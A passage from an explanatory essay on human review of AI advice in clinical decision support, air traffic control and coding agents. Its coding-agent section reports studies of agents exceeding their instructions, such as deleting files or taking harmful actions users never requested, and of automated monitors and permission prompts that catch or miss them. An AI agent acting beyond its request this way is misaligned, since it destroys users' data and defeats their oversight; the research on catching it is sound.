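The boundary of "time-critical" is less clear. The law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has left the term undefined, though the FDA's examples help a little. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that gives advice about chronic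 back pain can also escape enforcement, but not if the pain is acute and follows an injury. The FDA's time-critical examples even include a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements. A doctor may have hours to consider that prediction, so the category extends well beyond decisions made in seconds.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's previous final guidance dates from September 2022. A consultancy's copy, Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, allows a comparison with the text of January 2026:

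| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails Criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
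| Account of the method | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", with as much detail as suits the user |
| Presentation | No advice on the amount of information | Most relevant information first, with further detail available |

The 2022 text already included the time limit in Criterion 4, although Covington describes it as an addition. The FDA only removed it from Criterion 3, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in the agency's webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Sepsis alerts remain devices, as they were before the revision.

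The more important change concerns single recommendations. In 2022, the FDA warned that people are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when it is the only one offered than when it is part of a list. It dropped that warning in 2026. A reasonable argument for the change is that adding implausible diagnoses to a list wastes the doctor's time. But the software's developer will often be the one who decides whether only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out the right diagnosis, the doctor sees only a wrong answer, with no alternatives to consider.

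The advice on presentation seems sensible too, but it makes the choice of what to show first more important.

### How a TREWS alert worked

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that went into use in 2017. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe how it worked at a 285-bed community hospital:

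1. The software calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from the record as new measurements arrived. It had learned what to look for from five years of data from three hospitals.
2. A high risk wasn't enough to cause an alert. The software also waited for a sign that an organ was failing.
3. The alert brought the patient to the attention of nurses and doctors, who could open a TREWS page in the electronic record. They could also see how much different measurements had contributed to the risk.
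4. A clinician assessed the patient and recorded whether she thought he had sepsis.
5. The system helped the team coordinate and prompted them to take the steps that had to happen on time.

The wait in step 2 came from clinicians' feedback. Doctors wanted to confirm an alert by looking at the patient, and they might have dismissed one that came before any sign was visible. But waiting for a visible sign gives up some of the time that an early warning could have saved.

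Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians evaluated 53 per cent of the alerts within an hour, 73 per cent within three hours and 89 per cent overall. They confirmed sepsis in about 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated. By comparison, at other hospitals, fewer than 20 per cent of patients flagged under criteria similar to those of the previous alert had sepsis.

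The confirmation rate depends on the clinicians' judgement, so it isn't quite a measure of accuracy. If they wrongly dismissed a correct alert, the alert would look like a false alarm unless someone later checked the patient's outcome. TREWS also missed 18 per cent of sepsis cases, and explanations couldn't help with those because there was no alert to explain.

### Checking the patient instead of the model

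Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it checked whether each measurement had passed a fixed threshold, like the old alert. They had little time to look at which measurements had contributed most, and they did not think understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

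Instead, they relied on the patient. One emergency doctor remarked that the system couldn't help with things it couldn't detect, such as how someone looks at the bedside. This is a useful kind of independent review, but the clinician reviews the software's conclusion rather than its basis. A doctor can see that a patient is confused and breathing fast without knowing why the software flagged the patient.

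The clinicians did want some explanation, mostly before they had to act on an alert. They learned how TREWS behaved from experience, colleagues and training sessions where they could question its developers. One doctor wanted to know which patients' data the developers had used to build and test TREWS, and whether those patients resembled his own. That information is on the FDA's list for Criterion 4, and it could be useful even for an alert that fails the criterion. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned clinical trials and cases where they had dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

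These interviews come from one hospital that had taken to the system unusually well. We also can't determine from them how much TREWS influenced people. The doctors insisted that an alert could make them consider another diagnosis without swaying them, but they may have been unaware of its influence, just as the physicians who read chest X-rays seemed unaware of how much a box on the image affected them.

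### Did patients benefit?

Adams and colleagues (2022) published the main study of TREWS and patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine*. According to Physician's Weekly, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a reduction in mortality of 4.5 points for patients the system had also flagged as high risk.

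*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a relative reduction in mortality of 18.7 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points for the absolute reduction. These figures imply that mortality fell from roughly 17.6 to 14.3 per cent. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients.

That condition is far from certain, because nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response, although Scientific American calls the study a trial. An alert is easy to confirm when the patient has a fever and an obvious lung infection. If cancer treatment has masked the usual signs, confirmation may come late, and the patient may also be more likely to die however quickly anyone responds. A ward short of nurses may be slow to answer alerts and to do everything else. The bias could also make quick responses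 look less effective than they are, if doctors attend to the sickest patients first. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers measured.

Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study doesn't compare care with and without TREWS. It suggests that patients do better when clinicians respond quickly to a correct alert. It can't show whether the explanation on the screen helped clinicians respond more quickly or judge better. Several authors also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology.

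Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had looked at real-world outcomes. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, although faster treatment does not necessarily reduce deaths.

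More recently, two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego deployed a deep learning model called COMPOSER, which sent nurses an alert with the main reasons for its prediction. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis patients treated before and after the model's introduction, 6,217 in all, and estimated a 1.9-point fall in hospital deaths. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital. No group got the alert without reasons, so the study also can't show whether the reasons mattered.

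### An alert that repeats the doctor's suspicion

The Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals have used, did much worse in independent tests. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis.

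A local explanation could be useful here, even to a doctor in a hurry. If the alert listed "blood culture ordered" as its main reason, the doctor who ordered the culture would know that the alert was based mainly on her own suspicion. If it listed only a fast pulse and a high temperature, she might take it as independent confirmation. The explanation has to be faithful, because she is using it to judge where the alert came from.

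Staff can also stop reading alerts. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. In a separate test of the model, only 12 per cent of alerts were for patients with sepsis. With about seven false alarms for every real case, nurses have little reason to open the explanation for the next alert.

### Which test to order next

SepsisLab, a prototype by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, helps doctors find out whether a suspicion of sepsis is right, whereas most alerts explain why the software suspects it. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), they first studied why clinicians had stopped using a sepsis prediction tool in their hospital's records system. They concluded that the tool gave only a final answer, while doctors needed help earlier, when forming hypotheses and gathering data.

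SepsisLab predicts how a patient's risk will develop, displays the uncertainty of the prediction and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce it. We can express the idea as a simple calculation for each possible test *t*:

$$\text{benefit}(t) = U_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{after } t}]$$

*U* is the uncertainty of the prediction, and the second term is the uncertainty that we would expect to remain after seeing the result of the test. Suppose a patient's risk could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, a range of 60 points. If a lactate test would narrow the range to 20 points on average and a kidney test to 45, their benefits are 40 and 15 points, so the doctor should order the lactate test first. (The figures are invented, and a real choice would also depend on how quickly each result arrives.)

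The doctor can act on this kind of explanation. A list of contributing factors might show that an abnormal pulse raised the risk, but she probably knew about the pulse. Measuring lactate, if the software suggests it, can produce evidence that neither she nor the software has yet. The software could still mislead her if the model made a wrong prediction with high confidence, because there would be little estimated uncertainty for a test to reduce and the software would suggest none.

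Only six clinicians evaluated the SepsisLab prototype, and they did not use it to treat patients. Their response suggests that the design is worth testing, but not that it improves diagnosis. Despite the help it gives clinicians, SepsisLab would presumably count as a medical device under the FDA's rule, because decisions about sepsis are time-critical.

### Do clinicians catch errors when they have time?

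For slower decisions, the rule assumes that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too much. Two experiments give reason to doubt this.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Some vignettes came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it agreed with a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

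The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians made worse choices than they did on their own.

The FDA could fairly reply that these explanations fell short of its standard. In its depression example, a ranking meets the standard only if the doctor can read the underlying studies and see which ones match her patient. The experiment did not test that kind of evidence. But the full reports help only if the doctor opens them, and a busy doctor may read only the summary at the top of the screen, where the 2026 guidance encourages developers to put the most relevant information.

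In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations against a more systematic kind of error. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each vignette included a chest X-ray, symptoms and laboratory results.

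Each participant first judged two patient vignettes without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. In half of the design, the predictions came with explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced them. With a biased model, the highlights could fall on areas unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning.

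| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Standard model, no explanation | 76% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 62% |
| Biased model with explanation | 64% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the explanations recovered about two of them. Even that small recovery could be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may still have helped moderately, but the interval excludes a full recovery.

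The cost of the bias also depends on how common it is. Without explanations, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased model took away 11.3. If both kinds of prediction came from one system, it would do more harm than good once bias affected more than about a fifth of patients:

$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} \approx 0.20$$

The same calculation for the group with explanations gives about a third. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it rests on two differences between the groups with and without explanations, and both could be due to chance.

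Lack of time can't easily account for these results, because the clinicians were answering a survey and had no patient waiting. The type of explanation may be a better reason. A highlight on one X-ray can't show that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80. Learning this before using the system would prepare a doctor better, as the pathologists learned about prostate cancer grades. The FDA recommends describing test results for different groups of patients, and this description could reveal such a bias if the developer had found it.

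Both experiments weaken the assumption that an explanation and enough time make a clinician a reliable check on errors, though neither tests the FDA's rule directly. Software that reads X-rays is a device anyway, and clinicians reading a vignette can't examine the patient, whereas TREWS users could.

The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to see whether their software meets Criterion 4. Those tests could include recommendations that the developer knows to be wrong. If doctors say they understand the basis of a recommendation but still accept most of the wrong ones, the software has not enabled them to review its recommendations independently. A two-step workflow in those tests would show which errors the software introduced.

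## Air traffic control: timing as a design requirement

The FDA doubts that a professional can review time-critical advice, but Europe's aviation regulator expects people to work with such advice and asks developers to fit the explanation to the time available.

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and decides the order in which they use a runway. Suppose she is handling a busy block of airspace when an AI system predicts a *conflict*, meaning that two aircraft will come too close. The system proposes turning one of them onto a new heading and changing the other's altitude. She can accept, change or reject the proposal, but she may have only a minute or two to decide, and other pilots keep calling her on the radio. Unlike an X-ray, the traffic changes while she thinks, so advice that was good when it appeared may no longer work five minutes later.

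### What EASA expects from developers

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from *operational explainability*, which is for the people who use the system at work. EASA expects these users to get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system reached its result, with the right amount of detail and at the right time.

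A system that suggests a decision to the controller, such as a better landing sequence, needs special explanation, while a display that only sharpens what the controller sees does not. Ten objectives describe what the developer should do.

The first objective on content is to decide how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to the user's task. The explanation should be clear, unambiguous and relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. The explanation might give the system's goal, the conditions its training covered, its usual way of reasoning, the features of this situation that it considered, the trade-offs it made, or its data sources. A developer could test for relevance using deliberately wrong advice, as with the FDA's Criterion 4.

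EASA calls the amount of detail in an explanation the *level of abstraction*. It should depend on the task, the urgency, the user's expertise and her trust in the system. A novice may need a full account where an experienced controller needs only a phrase. If the system allows customisation, the user should be able to set the level herself. EASA also says that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. That is plausible, but using it as a design rule is risky because a controller who trusts the system too much would get the least help in noticing its errors.

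On timing, the developer should define when explanations become available, and the user should be able to request one, or more detail, when she needs it. EASA describes these possibilities:

- **Before the operation**, training gives the user what EASA calls "latent explainability". She learns how the system works and later supplies the explanation herself.
- **Before an action**, the system should inform her if the action will affect the operation. If an AI system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, for example, the pilots need to know first, because this changes how the aircraft flies.
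- **During an action**, she should get information about strategy with long-term effects. Information about short-term tactics should come earlier.
- **After an action**, she can get the explanation if the situation was too urgent for one to help at the time, or if she asks for it.

Under EASA's objective on validity, the developer should ensure that the explanation for each relevant output is valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting its objectives on content, detail and timing, but not this one. That is a serious gap, because a ten-second explanation leaves out nearly everything the system did, and the controller has no time to check whether it includes the part that mattered.

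The last two objectives concern warnings. Users need training in what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions it was not designed for. They also need warnings about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act.

### Not yet law

The 2024 text is guidance, and EASA says it is not definitive. EASA (2026) has since released a draft successor, Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to other AI techniques and more autonomous systems. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August. The draft keeps the distinction between explanations for users and for engineers, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still lists Issue 03 as proposed, so it had not replaced the 2024 text when that paper was written.

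Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but the September paper mentions only the first. The rulemaking concerns the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing, among others, so it could eventually affect controllers' tools and training.

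### Eight controllers, eleven situations

EASA assumes that controllers need explanations. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked air traffic control officers (ATCOs) whether they do. Earlier trials gave the researchers reason to ask. In two experiments they cite, controllers preferred a system that gave no explanation. The MAHALO project varied how much of the system's reasoning controllers saw and how closely its advice matched their own approach. Matching the controllers' approach had clear effects, but showing them more of the reasoning did not. In another project, controllers complained that explanations of predicted take-off delays cited factors with no operational relevance.

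Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries by video, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were instructors. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system had proposed a solution to a conflict, much like the one described above. For each of 11 goals the controllers might have, such as learning from the AI or resolving a disagreement with it, the researchers asked whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

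| The controller's situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining a decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Getting different advice on two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Learning new strategies from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Making a small change to the advice | 4 |
| Doubting a system that is new to her | 1, and 2 more on request |
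| Agreeing with the advice | 0, and 1 on request |

Controllers also strongly wanted explanations when they were worried about safety or suspected the AI was favouring some aircraft over others. But two said explanations of differing advice or new strategies mattered more after the operation than during live traffic.

The controllers were split on whether they would want an explanation when they disagreed with the system's advice. One said he or she mostly wouldn't need an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought an explanation could completely change a decision. Five of the eight saw no use for explanations from a system they doubted, partly because they would doubt the explanation too. EASA's expectation that distrustful users may want more detail therefore doesn't hold for everyone.

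Hardly anyone wanted an explanation when they agreed with the AI. Skipping it saves time, but if the controller and the AI have both overlooked a third aircraft, she has no reason to ask for an explanation.

The strong demand for explanations in reports also calls for caution. Controllers wanted help reconstructing what had happened, and two remarked that the AI could write the report to protect them. A report written to protect a controller is a justification, and may not show an investigator what led to the decision. Controllers also ranked reports and talks with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals, and safety as the most important, although with so few participants these differences could be due to chance.

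For live traffic, they suggested a "Why?" button, highlighting aircraft on the radar screen, and showing a few keywords, such as the headings that would separate two aircraft. One preferred text or pictures to audio, which is easy to mishear. For later review, they wanted explanations alongside a radar replay, because advice to turn left is hard to interpret without seeing the surrounding traffic.

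The controllers were giving opinions about an imaginary system, and they may misjudge what would help them, as the physicians who read chest X-rays seemed to. The study is better evidence of which explanations controllers would bother to open than of which would help them.

### A landing sequence at Alicante

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan et al., 2025) describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype that applies EASA's ideas about detail and timing. ISA is for the control tower at Alicante in Spain, where arrivals and departures share a single runway.

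According to *construal level theory*, people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. Someone might picture next year's holiday as a rest by the sea, then think about passports and a taxi the day before leaving. McDermott and Folds had used the theory to divide information for military commanders into six levels, from a main claim that takes ten seconds to absorb to complete data that take over an hour. ISA's designers studied the controllers' tasks, decided what information controllers needed at each point, and shortened the reading times. They then dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary, which left four.

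| When | What the controller sees | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during the operation | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds |
| Close to the action | Each aircraft's place in the sequence, with a short note when she hovers over it | Under 10 seconds |
| Close to the action, if she has time | The data and steps behind a change, when she clicks on the aircraft's number | Under 1 minute |
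| After the operation | A timeline of all the changes, for debriefing and training | 1 to 5 minutes |

ISA works out the sequence in two steps. A machine-learning model estimates when each arriving aircraft will land. An optimisation program then looks for the order that lets the last flight use the runway as early as possible, while keeping a minimum time between flights.

Here is an invented example with two aircraft and a minimum gap of two minutes. The arrival can land at 10:04 at the earliest. The table shows when the second aircraft would use the runway in each order.

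| | Departure goes first | Arrival goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Departure ready at 10:03 | **10:05** | 10:06 |
| Departure ready at 10:05 | 10:07 | **10:06** |

ISA initially puts the departure ahead of the arrival. If the departing aircraft then taxis more slowly than expected and won't be ready until 10:05, ISA swaps the two. When the controller hovers over the arrival, she sees that it should use the runway at 10:04, two minutes before the departure. The note on the departure shows its new time, 10:06, and that the arrival is now first.

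Venditti and colleagues say this level gives the main reason for a change, but their sample wording gives only times and positions. The controller can usefully compare the times with what she sees on the airfield, but she would have to click for the full data to learn that slow taxiing caused the swap. She would know what to check if the display included a note such as "departure delayed by taxiing", which would be almost as short.

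The theory also explains less of the design than the paper's title suggests. It fits the general overview before the work and the concrete notes close to the action. But it doesn't explain why the fullest account comes after the shift, when the events are no longer near. That account comes then because people have time to read it. The useful principle seems to be to fit explanations to the time people have to read them, which a designer could do without the theory.

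Controllers have tried early, simple prototypes of ISA. They wanted to be able to open more detail when traffic was calm and to see only the sequence and a brief explanation at peak times, and the designers followed this advice. The 2025 paper gives no figures on accuracy, workload or how often controllers rejected bad sequences, and its reading times are targets, not measurements. The team planned a final validation with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. Controllers' help in shaping the design is weaker evidence for ISA than a test of whether they make better decisions with it.

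### Is a busy controller better off without an explanation?

Suppose ISA changes the sequence 20 times in a busy hour. At the upper limits of the intended reading times, the short notes would take the controller over three minutes in total to read, and the full data would take 20 minutes. While she reads, she isn't watching the traffic. EASA warns that a long explanation can make a critical situation worse, while one that is too short may not give the user enough understanding.

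Most of the explanation could reasonably be moved to training, planning or debriefing. Controllers already learn this way. All eight controllers interviewed said explanations had been very important in their training. Instructors paused the simulator to explain complex situations, and some trainees later listened to recordings of their own sessions. With live traffic, instructors pointed at the radar screen and spoke, because written instructions took too long.

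This should work well for global explanations. A controller who has learned that ISA orders aircraft to finish with the runway as early as possible can often work out why it swapped two of them. She can also learn in advance which factors it ignores.

However, the controller can't learn from training what is different about this flight. If ISA moved a departure back because it was taxiing slowly, and she has just given its pilot a shorter route, the advice is out of date. She needs to know what triggered the change while she can still reject it. She also needs to be warned immediately if the system is operating in unsafe conditions. I would therefore keep the trigger and any such warning on the screen in a few words, and leave other explanations until she asks or finishes her shift.

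A debriefing comes too late for the aircraft involved, but it can improve later decisions if it covers the right cases. Controllers will want to discuss the advice they rejected. A supervisor should also replay a random sample of the advice that controllers accepted without asking for an explanation, because a mistake made by both the controller and the AI would otherwise go unnoticed.

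## Coding agents: approving plans and approving single actions

A coding agent is a program built around a language model. It takes a request in ordinary words, then acts on its own, reading files, editing code and running commands on the developer's computer until the task is done. One session can include hundreds of these steps.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the date format on her company's invoices. The agent corrects the function that prints the date, then proposes deleting a folder called "invoices" to make room for new sample invoices that would test the fix. The folder may contain old samples, or the only copies of last year's real invoices.

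The agent can ask for her approval at different points:

- **At the plan:** it describes what it intends to do, and she approves, changes or rejects the plan before any work starts.
- **At each action:** a permission prompt asks her to allow or refuse one step, such as the deletion, before it runs.
- **At the finished change:** she reads the new code, usually as a *diff*, which shows the lines that the agent added and removed.

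The plan might only include the step "produce new samples". The diff would show the corrected function but might show nothing about the folder if the project's version history doesn't cover it. The permission prompt is the only moment when the deletion is definite and she can still prevent it.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers planned with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but they also set limits beforehand and watched it as it ran. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

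### Plans rejected, prompts approved

Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post by Anthropic, which makes the agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rejection rate for prompts at 7 per cent and attributed it to *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

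The gap between 39 and 3 per cent doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another method or has remembered something she forgot to ask for. But most commands are routine, and she should approve those. A developer who refused three prompts in 100 at random would have the same rejection rate as one who refused the three dangerous ones.

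It is still plausible that developers give plans more thought than permission prompts. A developer sees a plan once, in prose, while thinking about the task, whereas prompts interrupt other work dozens of times. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

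Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The company gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model to block risky actions without asking the user. Auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
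| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers alone stopped 143 commands, the check alone stopped 937, and the two together stopped 943. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall rate they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people too.

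Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain this drop, but part of it may come from differences between testers, because those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 per cent rate applies to developers in general. The company was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to make that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if it disappeared. They may also not have known what mattered in an unfamiliar project. The developer with the invoices would probably check a command more carefully if it named her invoice folder.

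The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the check to catch. In the company's earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the check missed about nine (17 per cent). It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a language model graded the sessions.

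Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conditions were favourable for human reviewers, because the prompts described each action, 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, and actions such as spending money or sending a message are easy to understand. People still approved about 40 per cent of the excessive actions.

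### Commands and their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had misused files or could have done so. It found that permission prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files.

In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, edited the file and searched the result. It could have described the change in one sentence. Short commands can be just as opaque. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents.

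Prompts without useful information contributed to 31 of the 290 reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who get many prompts they can't interpret will eventually allow everything. That seems likely, but public reports can't establish it or show how often things go wrong, since people rarely report uneventful sessions.

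Developers try to work out the effects for themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: about 48 per cent said they read prompts carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. About 32 per cent checked which file the prompt named. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and at requests they had not expected.

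These are sensible things to check, but a developer has to infer most of them from the command. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else. People may also overstate how carefully they read when they report on themselves. If nearly half of the testers in the planted-command study also read carefully, most of those careful readers must still have approved the dangerous command.

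Being careful in general doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approvals.

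One habit, inspecting diffs, did go with closer review. Developers who did this were less likely to approve several types of risky action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who read diffs may also just be more careful about details.

### What a useful prompt would state

This evidence suggests that a prompt should cover the following points:

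- **Effect:** what will be different after the action. The developer needs this because the same command can do very different things in different projects.
- **Scope:** which files, accounts or people the action will affect. In the study of 290 reports, 42 per cent of the cases with a known scope involved harm outside the project. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81 per cent were more willing to grant access with clear limits.
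- **Reversibility:** whether she can undo the action, and how. Deleting a file that has a backup is a nuisance, while deleting the only copy is a loss. In 40 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users never fully recovered their data.
- **Departure from the request:** whether she asked for this action or approved it in the plan. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than she wanted.

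The last point is easy to overlook because it isn't a property of the command. But when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted agents, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Yan's participants had a description of each action and still approved many that were outside the request, so clearly explaining an action's effect probably isn't enough to prevent this.

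Here is how the invoice prompt might look with these points in it (the details are invented):

| | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Command alone | `rm -r invoices` |
| Effect | Deletes 1,240 files. |
| Scope | Everything in the "invoices" folder. 1,228 of the files are older than this session. |
| Reversibility | No backup found. You cannot undo this. |
| Departure from the request | You asked for a new date format. Neither your request nor the approved plan mentions deleting files. |

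The prompt could also offer an alternative, such as putting the new samples in a new folder. She would then choose between deleting the files and keeping them, rather than between letting the agent continue and delaying it.

No experiment has shown that prompts like this one improve decisions. Wu and colleagues list the benefit of previewing an action's effects as a hypothesis for future studies. Someone could test it by planting dangerous commands, as in the study of 1,053 testers, and showing half the reviewers the command alone. The test should use the reviewers' own projects, or at least projects they know well.

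A computer can't always predict an action's effects, so another approach is to run the action without making it final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It shows both the agent and the user what each command did. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still held for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

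This lets the user review what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password, so the system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. The user also has to notice the remaining problems in her final review. The agents failed to question three changes that looked to them like part of the task.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

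Better prompts take longer to read, and nobody will read hundreds of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes deeper than wording. In their view, the way companies design agents weakens the people who are supposed to supervise them:

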